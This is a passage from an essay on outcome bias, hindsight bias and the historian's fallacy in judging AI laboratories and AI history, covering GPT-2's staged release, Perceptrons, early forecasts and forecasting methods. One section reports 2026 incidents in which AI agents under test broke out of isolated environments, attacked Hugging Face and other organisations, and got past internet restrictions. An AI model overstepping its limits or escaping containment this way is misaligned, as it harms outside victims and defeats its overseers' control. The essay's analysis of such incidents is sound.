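That calculation assumes she hears about every near miss. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), a study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights found that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA put less emphasis on safety. If careful teams report all their near misses and careless teams report only a quarter, careful teams report a near miss in 10% of tests and careless teams in 7.5%. A reported near miss then lowers the probability that a team is careless from 50% to 43%. The laboratory that publishes the most near misses may therefore be the safest. Critics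 who treat each disclosure as proof of recklessness give laboratories a reason to disclose less.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs from a short prompt, but withheld the full version and released a much smaller one. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the announcement, explained that OpenAI was worried people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and said it would discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* reported that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

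People have since cited GPT-2 as a case of needless alarm, because little visible harm followed. But the public did not have a model of the full size until August, so both OpenAI and its critics would have expected a lack of misuse before then. In August two graduate students published their own version of the full-sized model, and OpenAI released the original three months later. The period after that is a much better test, and it suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the safety of an immediate release in February, when people had had less time to study the model and build tools for detecting its text.

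How far should the lack of harm change anyone's mind? Suppose that in February there was a 10% chance that releasing the full model would lead to serious misuse, and that the public would notice such misuse half the time. If nobody notices any, the chance that it happened falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.05$$

The lack of visible harm halves the probability, but it can't show that 10% was an unreasonable estimate in February, since nine out of ten risks of that size never materialise.

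Whether a 10% risk justified the delay depends on how much harm the delay did and how much damage it could prevent. If holding the model back would have prevented all the damage, it was worthwhile as long as the damage would have been more than ten times as great as the harm from the delay. If it would have prevented only a fifth of the damage, the damage would have to be more than fifty times as great. The strongest criticism seems to be that the delay might prevent only part of the damage, because other groups could build a similar model within months, which a careful critic could have predicted in February. Some researchers also objected at the time that withholding the model stopped others from checking OpenAI's work. Both criticisms would be just as good if somebody had misused GPT-2 badly in December, because neither depends on the outcome.

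OpenAI had a further reason for its decision about GPT-2. It expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish, and wanted to start working them out. Like a fire drill, this kind of practice can be worthwhile even if the feared harm never happens, although people can reasonably ask whether it was in this case. Supporters of the decision can make the opposite error of treating the large amount of spam written by later, far more capable models as proof that OpenAI was right about GPT-2.

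### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026 several laboratories found that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had reached computers outside the test environments. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

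The breaches show that the barriers failed, but not that it was unreasonable to rely on them when running such tests. Whether it was reasonable depends on what the laboratories knew about their agents, how they had checked the isolation, whether anyone was watching and could stop the test, and what they would have risked by releasing a model without finding out what it could do. A laboratory that skipped the tests would have avoided these incidents but might have exposed many more people to an unexamined model.

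The word "misconfigured" gives stronger grounds for criticism than the breaches do, because it describes a fault that existed before anything went wrong and that somebody might have found by checking. A reviewer can guard against outcome bias by asking whether she would criticise the same fault if the agents had stayed inside. If an hour-long check would have found it, she probably should criticise it. If the fault was obscure and the team had already made thorough checks, the criticism may rest on little more than the result.

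Outsiders without the records can use the breaches as evidence, but they have to account for whether the breaches were independent and how many tests were run. With the figures from the worked example, three independent accidents in three tests would raise the chance of carelessness from 50% to 98%. If one mistake caused all three, they are closer to a single accident, and the chance is about 80%. A careful team with an accident rate of 5% should expect three accidents in 60 tests.

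Results can also reveal facts about the precautions, as the missing gun did in *Sherrod*. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The delay is fair evidence about how closely OpenAI was monitoring the test, and the level of monitoring was part of the decision to run it.

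The delay also shows how a laboratory can depend on other people's vigilance. An agent might leave a test and enter a small company's network, where an engineer working late happens to notice and disconnects the machine before the agent does any damage. The laboratory could truthfully report that nobody was harmed. But its own precautions failed completely, and anyone judging the test should treat it almost as if she had not noticed the intrusion. If the laboratory had arranged beforehand for the company to watch for intrusions, her action would count in its favour, because it would have been part of the plan.

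Each incident also changes how people should judge the next decision. Baron and Hershey note that a result can't improve the decision that led to it, but it can teach people about the odds in similar cases, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck does. In April, a laboratory might reasonably have thought it unlikely that agents would leave a test environment, but by August it could not. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Although this was far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, the decision to go ahead with that run deserves closer scrutiny than the decision to run the July test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July. Whether the later decision was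 reasonable depends on what protection OpenAI had added in the meantime.

A laboratory might defend the tests by saying that they uncovered a danger nobody had understood. If the discovery was an accident, this defence shows outcome bias in the laboratory's favour. The defence is good only if the tests were likely to produce such knowledge and the knowledge was worth the risk.

### Precautions that work and then look unnecessary

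Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs. On 1 January 2000 very little went seriously wrong, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth.

We would expect New Year's Day 2000 to be quiet whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the programs had never been dangerous, so the quiet day gives no reason to prefer either explanation. AI laboratories should expect people to judge their precautions the same way. If a laboratory spends a year strengthening the barriers around its agents and none of them escapes, someone will question whether the work was needed.

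The obvious objection is that this argument can excuse any precaution. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, published by an association of workplace health specialists, alludes to the joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that it works. If harm proves that a precaution was too weak and safety proves that it was effective, no outcome can count against the precaution.

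People do give precautions too much credit. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman had a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would therefore have raised her chance only to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$$

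The X-ray could not have justified treatment, and it had its own costs and risks. Still, on a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to order it an average of 11 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 17 when she did not. They rated the decision to skip it −9 and −1 respectively. Many people would probably judge a useless safety test of an AI model just as favourably.

A safe outcome alone can't justify a precaution, but there is usually other evidence. Before 2000, programmers could test for the Y2K bug by setting a computer's clock forward. If the software failed, they knew that the repair had fixed a real fault. After 2000, it was clear that some countries that had spent little on repairs had also escaped serious trouble, which suggests that much of the money spent elsewhere was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries often relied less on computers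 and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Quite possibly, many of the repairs were needed even though much of the spending was unnecessary.

An AI laboratory can collect evidence on whether a safety barrier is needed by logging how often agents try to leave a test and how often the barrier stops them. If the barrier stops 40 attempts in 1,000 tests, the laboratory has good evidence that it is needed. If there are no attempts in 1,000 tests, and the laboratory has checked that it would have noticed them, the barrier may be more than those models require. The laboratory might still keep it for the next model, which could behave differently, but it should then say what result would persuade it to stop. It should write down that result and its estimate of the risk beforehand, so that knowing the outcome cannot influence either.

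## The historian's fallacy in accounts of AI's past

David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) defines the historian's fallacy as assuming that someone who lives through an event knows as much about it at the time as a historian does later. People who study older decisions in AI often lack written risk estimates, which would give some record of what a laboratory knew, and they can easily credit researchers with knowledge that nobody had yet.

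Fischer's example was Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. People often argue that the United States should have seen the attack coming because there were so many signs of it. Fischer drew on the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who had shown that innumerable other signs pointed elsewhere. Suppose an intelligence office receives 500 reports in a month, and ten of them suggest an attack on Hawaii. An analyst sees the ten among 490 others, but a historian who searches the archive for "Hawaii" sees only the ten. The analyst may still have been negligent if the ten were more specific or better sourced than the rest, but the historian would have to read the other 490 to find out.

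Matthew Arnold had described a loosely related mistake in his 1880 essay *The Study of Poetry*. He warned that a critic who studies an old poem as a stage in the development of a nation's language may come to overrate it as poetry. Fischer's historian instead misjudges what people knew.

### The missing premise

The faulty argument usually goes like this:

1. Fact X was relevant to the decision.
2. We know X.
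3. So the people who made the decision knew X, or should have known it.
4. So they made a mistake.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two without the further premise that X was available at the time and that a competent person in the same position would have looked for it.

That premise is sometimes true, but it was false in the invented case because the training method came out five months after the forecast. If the method had appeared the previous November at the field's main conference, the complaint would be fair. If it had appeared that November in an obscure journal on another subject, whether the complaint was fair would depend on how thorough a search the forecast warranted, given that a wrong guess could cost the laboratory $2.5 million.

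Step 4 can fail too. Even if the forecaster should have found the method, the laboratory was right to wait unless the method would have raised her forecast above the break-even point.

### Mistakes that resemble it

Writers often confuse the historian's fallacy with several other mistakes that come from looking back. Each of these invented claims about Pearl Harbor contains a different one.

| Claim | Mistake |
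|---|---|
| "The commanders knew which reports were the real warnings." | Historian's fallacy: crediting people with knowledge they lacked |
| "Anyone reading those reports would have put the chance of an attack at 80%." | Hindsight bias: an inflated probability |
| "They were fools not to share files as a modern agency would." | Presentism: judging people by present values or ideas |
| "Everything that happened in the Pacific in the 1930s led to that morning." | Reading history backwards: selecting and interpreting earlier events to fit the result |

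Writers use the term "presentism" in different ways. Møller (2020), in *Reading History Forward*, equates it with reading history backwards and cites Fischer in support. Separating the two is still useful, because someone can condemn the past by present values without misunderstanding how events unfolded.

Historians also disagree about whether judging the past by present values is always a mistake. Quakers and others objected to slavery on moral grounds in the 18th century, so a historian who condemns slaveholders is using an argument that people made at the time.

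Reading history backwards can affect the questions scholars ask, as well as their answers. Møller's main example is research on medieval parliaments, including some of his own. Political scientists knew that parliaments came to limit the power of kings, so they defined parliaments by that role and asked what had made it possible. But rulers first summoned these assemblies when it suited them, as a way of exercising power. Scholars who began with the later institution had little reason to ask why a king would want a parliament.

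### Explaining what has already happened

Histories also explain events, and an explanation can make an uncertain event look inevitable. In *Bound to Happen*, Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019) call this "explanation bias", meaning that people are more certain about the cause of an event than the evidence justifies. It differs from hindsight bias, which concerns whether anyone could have foreseen the event.

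The historian Eric Hobsbawm described America's ruling elites around the time of the 1898 war with Spain as "headed by Theodore Roosevelt". Roosevelt was Assistant Secretary of the Navy when the war began and became president in 1901. Mukharji and Zeckhauser, who cite this example, suspect that historians exaggerate his earlier importance because they know what he became.

They also counted articles in three American newspapers during the 30 days before and after Donald Trump's surprise victory in 2016. Before looking at the counts, they chose most of their search terms to represent groups thought to favour Trump or Hillary Clinton.

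| Search term | Articles before | Articles after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor whites | 206 | 318 | 1.54 |
| Working-class men | 97 | 182 | 1.88 |
| Blue-collar men | 30 | 66 | 2.20 |
| Suburban women | 87 | 50 | 0.57 |
| College-educated women | 45 | 29 | 0.64 |
| College-educated men | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Populism | 259 | 595 | 2.30 |
| Globalization | 82 | 217 | 2.65 |

A general increase in election coverage can't explain this, because articles mentioning the groups that favoured Clinton became less common. Mukharji and Zeckhauser argue that such a narrow result should not have changed the explanations so much. But the searches were crude. Any article containing both words counted under "poor whites", even if it didn't try to explain the result. Reporters also had good reason to write about the winner's supporters after the election. The counts clearly show that attention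 shifted, but they are weak evidence that anyone became overconfident about the cause.

Studies of Wikipedia provide more direct evidence. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, note that hindsight bias can appear in written work such as Wikipedia articles. When psychologists compared articles from before and after a wide range of events, they found no sign of the bias in most articles, but strong evidence of it in those about disasters. Readers who had never heard of an event showed hindsight bias after reading a biased article about it, and readers who already had the bias showed more of it. Many people know AI's early failures only from short summaries, which could affect them in the same way.

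### *Perceptrons* and the decline of neural networks

The best-known story of failure in early AI is about neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units loosely modelled on neurons. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do.

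In a popular version of the story, the book revealed a fatal flaw, researchers gave up, and the field lost about 15 years until people started training networks with several layers in the 1980s. Some people add that Minsky and Papert should have known better, because an extra layer removes the flaw.

The flaw is easy to demonstrate. Take a unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The unit turns on when

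$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > t$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $t$ is a threshold. Suppose it should turn on when exactly one input is 1, a rule called "exclusive-or". Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be greater than $t$, and $t$ can't be negative, or the unit would turn on when both inputs are 0. But if both weights are greater than $t$, so is their sum, and the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights can avoid this.

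An intermediate unit solves the problem. It turns on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. The inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, so when both are on it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. This is below its threshold of 0.5, so it correctly stays off.

Researchers knew about this solution long before 1969. For his thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of them and collected what they had written at the time about networks with several layers.

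| Year | Author | View of networks with several layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | J. K. Hawkins, in a review of the field | They can compute any logical function, but nobody has found a general way to teach the intermediate layers |
| 1962 | Rosenblatt | An efficient way of training the earlier connections is among the main unsolved problems |
| 1962 | Bernard Widrow, Stanford | One procedure has worked in small experiments |
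| 1965 | Nils Nilsson, Stanford Research Institute | No efficient rules exist for training every layer |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | Their "intuitive judgement" is that the extension to several layers is "sterile", but researchers should find out |
| 1970 | David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt | The simple perceptron was only a first step, and more complicated networks might do interesting things |

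A critic who says that an extra layer solves exclusive-or is correct, but everyone in the dispute could have said the same. They lacked a reliable way to find the weights, and the critic commits the historian's fallacy if he assumes that they had one.

Part of the method that later succeeded in training multilayer networks was already available in control engineering. That method, backpropagation, starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, but control engineers, including Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson, had published closely related calculations in the early 1960s for problems such as finding the best flight path.

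But the perceptron's units were either on or off. A tiny change in a weight usually made no difference to the output, so the calculation could not show how to adjust the weight. Someone would have had to notice the engineers' method, see that it applied to learning, and replace the units with ones that responded gradually. Widrow was an engineer with every reason to find such a method, and he told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". His failure is good evidence that ordinary diligence would not have been enough, so it seems unfair to blame Minsky and Papert for missing the method too.

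A better criticism relies only on what people knew in 1969. Minsky and Papert had proved theorems about perceptrons with one adjustable layer, but nothing comparable about networks with more. They offered only an opinion about those, and "sterile" was a strong word for it. They did say it was an opinion, though later accounts often repeat the word without mentioning this. Block made much the same criticism in 1970, complaining that they had treated a first step as the final structure. He also pointed out that people are bad at some of the tasks in the book, such as seeing whether a large number of dots is odd or even.

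The dates also make it hard to blame the book for the decline. By about 1966, Widrow's group had turned to antennas and signal filters, and the Stanford Research Institute group had turned to a mobile robot. An official at the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book came out. Minsky had been making similar arguments in public since around 1960, and those may have contributed to the decline. But researchers also had a lot of trouble with their own machines, and the growth of American science funding slowed from about 1965.

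Hindsight may have distorted some of this evidence too. Olazaran made his research trip to the United States in 1989, when neural networks were popular again. Widrow told him that the book's results had been "pretty much irrelevant" because Widrow's group was working on more sophisticated networks. Widrow may have thought so when he first read the book, but by 1989 that was a much more comfortable opinion to remember having held, so the papers from the 1960s are better evidence.

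The accepted story also changed as neural networks lost and regained support. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran describes an "official history" in which the debate showed that researchers had to abandon neural networks. He attributes this history to the success of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the history. Papert (1988) complained that the standard version cast him in a romantic story like a fairy tale. Readers had first taken *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were hopeless and later as a blunder that held them back, though its argument about single-layer perceptrons remained sound.

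Olazaran goes further in his thesis and argues that technical superiority can't explain why one side won, because the dispute was about which side was superior. That is a useful warning against reading the result back into the 1960s, but his evidence suggests that technical problems mattered a lot. Widrow said he switched because he could not train several layers and his antennas worked.

It is also unclear whether the field lost 15 years. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that building neural networks in hardware would have been unaffordable with the chips of the time. Rosenblatt's former funder Marshall Yovits also doubted that more money would have helped. If they are right, discovering backpropagation in 1969 might have led to some interesting papers but few useful machines.

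### Who made the early predictions

Rosenblatt appears in another familiar story, in which early AI researchers promised thinking machines within a few years and lost their funding when they failed to deliver. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". In his 1962 book he listed 15 unsolved problems and described two of them as baffling. But some of the excitement came from Rosenblatt himself, who had written in 1959 that his machine was the first "capable of having original ideas".

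Another often-cited quotation is even less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Even if he did say it, it would be weak evidence of what AI researchers in general expected.

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, made the optimistic claim that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems it listed. People sometimes exaggerate this too, and say that the proposers expected to solve AI in one summer, which is a much larger claim.

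Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this history in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He concluded that the hype between 1956 and 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it, and that the boldest forecasts came from a few people. One of them, Herbert Simon, wrongly predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

It is harder to say whether Simon should have known better. By 1965 computers could prove theorems and play passable draughts, which had recently seemed to require intelligence. Researchers discovered the difficulty of ordinary vision and common sense largely by trying to program them. A critic who cites those difficulties needs to show that someone could have recognised them by 1965.

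The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is the best evidence that someone could have foreseen AI's difficulties at the time. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that early successes on narrow problems would not extend to tasks in which people rely on context and tolerate ambiguity. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined his critique in a paper on five famous AI predictions and thought that it had held up well. They were also fairly sympathetic to the Dartmouth proposal, which came from leading experts with good reasons for optimism. Muehlhauser guessed that Dreyfus would have persuaded him in the 1960s but said he could not be confident of this. His doubt is sensible, because Dreyfus's argument is much easier to accept for someone who knows how the next 20 years went.

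A reader of the case studies by Armstrong and his colleagues objected that famous predictions are a selected sample. People remember Simon because he was spectacularly wrong, and Dreyfus partly because he was right about so much. The case studies are still useful for examining how particular people reasoned, but we can't use them to estimate how often experts or their critics were right.

### A sceptic of scaling in March 2022

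On 10 March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. He criticised the idea that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, would lead to general intelligence. He argued that scaling had made language models more fluent without making them reliably truthful or able to reason, and that its benefits might already be diminishing. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which reasoned much better than earlier models, and people began to cite the essay's title as a blunder.

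A fair judgement of Marcus's reasoning in March 2022 has to start with what he could have read by then, because GPT-4's later abilities can't show that he reasoned badly. Some of the evidence available then supported him. In December 2021 DeepMind reported that its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher gained less from scale in logical and mathematical reasoning than in areas such as reading comprehension. TruthfulQA, which tested whether models repeat common falsehoods, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that models get better at predicting text at a regular rate as they grow, but their formulas could not predict when a model would be able to solve a mathematics problem. Anyone who now says that those formulas made GPT-4's abilities obvious credits readers in 2022 with knowledge that came later.

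Other published evidence went against him. In late January 2022, researchers at Google reported that large models did much better on reasoning problems when prompted to write out their intermediate steps. They presented this as a way to improve on tasks where larger models had otherwise shown little progress. This supported Marcus's claim that size alone was not enough, but it also suggested that the wall might be easy to get around. The paper was directly relevant to his argument and had been public for about six weeks when his essay appeared, so it is fair to criticise him for not taking it more seriously. But a magazine essay can take weeks to edit, so this is a smaller fault than it would be in an essay published that summer.

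The MATH score that surprised professional forecasters came in June, too late to count against him. The model that achieved it was very large, but it had also received extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its steps, so the score did not test scale alone.

Marcus's title is harder to defend than his argument. The evidence in March 2022 showed slow progress on some abilities and fast progress on others, which is a poor basis for announcing a wall. A reader could have made that objection on the day the essay came out. His supporters can't rely on hindsight either. If a much larger model disappoints in some later year, that won't show that he had good evidence for a wall in 2022.

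## Methods for reducing the four errors

To judge Marcus's essay fairly, a critic has to reconstruct what Marcus could have read by March 2022. Forecasters who write down their evidence at the time save later critics this work. Other methods can improve the forecast itself, but only if forecasters use them before they record a number.

### Before seeing other people's numbers

The simplest protection against anchoring is to write down an estimate before looking at anyone else's. In a group, each member does this privately. The organiser then shows everyone all the estimates, the members explain their reasons, and anyone who wants to can revise. The organiser keeps both the original and revised estimates.

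Hiding the numbers has a cost, because other people's estimates are often good evidence. Suppose 25 forecasters estimate a benchmark score, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 10/√25, or 2 points. Now suppose they all first see an estimate by a 26th person, who is no better than they are, and give it half the weight. The standard deviation of each forecaster's error falls from 10 points to about 7, but for the group's average it rises from 2 points to

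$$\sqrt{(0.5\times 10)^2 + \left(0.5\times \frac{10}{\sqrt{25}}\right)^2} \approx 5.1$$

The group has become less accurate, even though each forecaster has become more accurate, because all 25 now share one person's mistake. Someone who wants the best estimate for their own use should therefore look at other people's numbers, but a group that wants a good average should collect everyone's estimates before anyone sees the others'. A forecasting website could do this by hiding the crowd's forecast from each user until they enter their own.

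In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), people first gave private probabilities that each of 28 psychology experiments would replicate. They then spent two weeks in a prediction market, trading contracts that paid out if an experiment replicated, so the price showed the group's current probability. The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.46 in the survey and 0.40 in the market. The Brier score fell only from 0.24 to 0.22, which could be chance. Because everyone answered the survey first, the results can't show whether making a private estimate improved the trading.

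*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system in which ten AI agents research each question separately. On one set of questions, a single agent had a Brier score of 0.1182 and a simple average of the ten had 0.1140. When another AI model read all ten forecasts and produced its own, the score was worse than the average, at 0.1168, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The score improved to 0.1125 when a model looked for points on which the agents disagreed and searched for facts that would settle them. These differences are small and the agents aren't people, but it would probably help people, too, to argue about the facts behind their forecasts before anyone moves towards anyone else's number.

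A forecaster working alone has no other forecasts to average with her own, but she can start from more than one number. In the invented case, starting from the best score of 2024 led to 20%, and starting from the rate at which scores had been rising would have led to 35%. With both figures, the forecaster would have seen that her answer depended heavily on her starting point. She would then have had to decide which starting point deserved more weight. Averaging the two results isn't always right, since some starting points have little to do with the question. Survey organisers can check for the same problem by varying the wording at random, as AI Impacts did.

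### While making the estimate

Another method is to consider the opposite. Before settling on a number, the forecaster writes down why it might be too low and why it might be too high. This should reduce anchoring if anchors work partly by bringing to mind facts that fit them. In Slovic and Fischhoff's experiment, considering the opposite also reduced the effect of knowing a result, but did not remove it.

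The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" applies a similar idea to plans. People imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down why. In January 2025 the laboratory could have imagined that it was December, that the model had scored above 80%, and that the security was not ready. Someone might well have written that another group had published a better training method. Although nobody could have known about the June paper, anyone could have given some probability to a paper like it. A reviewer could therefore blame the forecaster for ignoring that possibility without committing the historian's fallacy.

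A vivid story about failure may make failure seem too likely, just as a real outcome seems inevitable once people have explained it. So the laboratory should also imagine that the model scored 65% and that the new security went unused. The exercise produces reasons, but someone still has to judge how probable they are.

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast more accurately comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. In each of four years from 2011 to 2015, the team gave volunteers 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned the volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and taught people to look up how often similar events happen, average separate estimates, revise in proportion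 to new evidence, and watch for common biases. In the first year, another group learned to question assumptions and work through best and worst cases, which is the closest the project came to testing a premortem.

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability training | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario training | 113 | 152 | 11% |
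| 2012–13, both combined | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14, both, with political science added | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15, much the same | 131 | 102 | 7% |

An improvement of 10% would take a score from 0.20 to 0.18, which is a good result for an hour of training. Trained forecasters stayed more accurate than untrained ones to the end of each nine-month season. Practice without training helped less, since people who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues analysed the first two years and found that working in teams and putting the best forecasters together also helped.

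The comparison includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so it would overstate the benefit of the training if the training led weaker forecasters to give up. The published averages for the fourth year put the untrained group ahead, presumably because somebody swapped two numbers. It is also unclear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who said they had compared the event with similar past events were more accurate. But they may have chosen that box on easier questions. The project measured accuracy, so its results don't show whether anyone became less prone to anchoring.

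Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) measured anchoring in *Debiasing Decisions*. In two experiments in Pittsburgh, people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a computer game about them for about an hour. The video explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The game also made players commit the biases, told them how badly they had done and gave them practice. Everyone took a bias test before the training, straight after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. The table gives the fall in bias since the first test, as an effect size ($d$).

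| | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, straight after | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Anchoring, 12 weeks later | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Three other biases combined, straight after | 1.68 | 0.69 |
| Three other biases combined, 8 weeks later | 1.11 | 0.66 |

The anchoring results come from 238 people, of whom 192 completed the later test. The effects are large for such short training, and most of the improvement lasted. But both groups received training, so we can't tell how much of the fall in anchoring came from taking a similar test for the second or third time. The anchoring test was also fairly unreliable, meaning its items did not correlate strongly with one another.

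The experiment on three other biases shows that knowing about a bias is different from avoiding it. Straight after the training, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 at recognising the biases, against 59 for people who had played the game, but the players' own bias had fallen more than twice as much. One of the three was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes, and training against it may also help outside the laboratory. Sellier et al. (2019) gave business students a game about confirmation bias either before or after an exercise in one of their courses, without telling them that the two were connected. The students who played first made better decisions in the exercise.

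Morewedge and colleagues tried to reduce six biases, but these did not include hindsight bias or outcome bias. Their results are therefore not evidence that an hour of training would help someone review a decision after it has gone wrong.

### Writing the forecast down

A written probability protects against false memory, but a fuller record can help with the other errors too. If the forecaster in the invented case had used several starting points and arrived at 30%, her record might look like this.

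| Entry | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 January 2025 |
| Question | Will our next model score at least 80% on the benchmark by 31 December 2025? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if our testing team measures 80.0% or more on every problem in the January 2025 version, with one attempt per problem and no web access. No if the score is lower or the model isn't ready. Void if we can no longer run that version. |
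| Starting points | 20%, from the best score of 2024, which was 61%. 35%, from the speed of progress, because another rise of 14 points would reach 75%. 30%, from similar benchmarks, of which 6 out of 20 gained at least 19 points in a year. |
| Probability | 30% |
| Evidence consulted | Public scores up to 10 January, papers from the field's two main conferences in 2024, and our own training plan. I did not search other fields. |
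| Why it could be higher | Someone may publish a better training method. |
| Why it could be lower | The problems that models still fail may be the hardest ones. |
| Decision | Wait. Building the security now is cheaper only if the probability is above 40%. |
| Next review | 1 July, or as soon as any public score passes 70%. |

The entry for the decision makes outcome bias easier to spot, because a critic who condemns the choice to wait has to dispute the 30%, the costs or the arithmetic. The list of evidence makes the historian's fallacy easier to spot too. It includes the places where the forecaster did not look, so a critic can argue about whether she should have.

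A forecaster's starting points give some sign of anchoring, which her final forecast alone could not. If she wrote down starting points of 20%, 35% and 30% and then forecast 20%, a reader could ask why she stayed with the first. If a paper published in June led her to raise her forecast in July, she should add the new number with its own date and leave the old one as it is.

Such a record takes perhaps an hour to write, which is too long for every small forecast but reasonable for a decision worth $1 million. It is never complete, because nobody can list everything that influenced a judgement. People who expect the record to be used against them may also protect themselves by giving vague reasons and probabilities close to 50%.

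In the study of 28 replications, Chandrashekar and colleagues told forecasters in advance that success meant a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Sixteen of the 28 experiments, or 57%, met this standard. The survey forecast was 65% and the market forecast was 70%. Because these predictions were recorded beforehand, they can be compared with the results without relying on readers who say afterwards that they knew which findings were weak. The market favoured the wrong outcome for 10 of the 28 experiments. Its Brier score of 0.22 was only a little better than the 0.245 obtained by giving every experiment a 57% chance.

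With so few experiments, the market's overestimate of 13 percentage points could be due to chance, though earlier similar projects found an overestimate of 14 points. Even with fixed criteria, the researchers' overall conclusion about whether the original had replicated differed, for some experiments, from the result under the criterion. Chandrashekar and colleagues fixed the forecasts in advance but not their own plan for analysing them, so they ask readers to treat their findings as exploratory.

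### When reviewing a decision

Telling reviewers to ignore the result does little good. Most of Baron and Hershey's participants who said that results should not count still let them affect their judgements. For hindsight bias, Pohl and Hell reported in 1996 that neither a full explanation of the bias nor repeated testing reduced it.

In a more recent experiment, 90 people recruited from psychology courses at Heidelberg University learned about hindsight bias in detail and then read some of Slovic and Fischhoff's stories. When they were told the outcome and tried to answer as if they did not know it, they gave that outcome an average probability of 59%, compared with 50% when they had not yet seen an outcome. The effect size was 0.36, about the average in older research. There was no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

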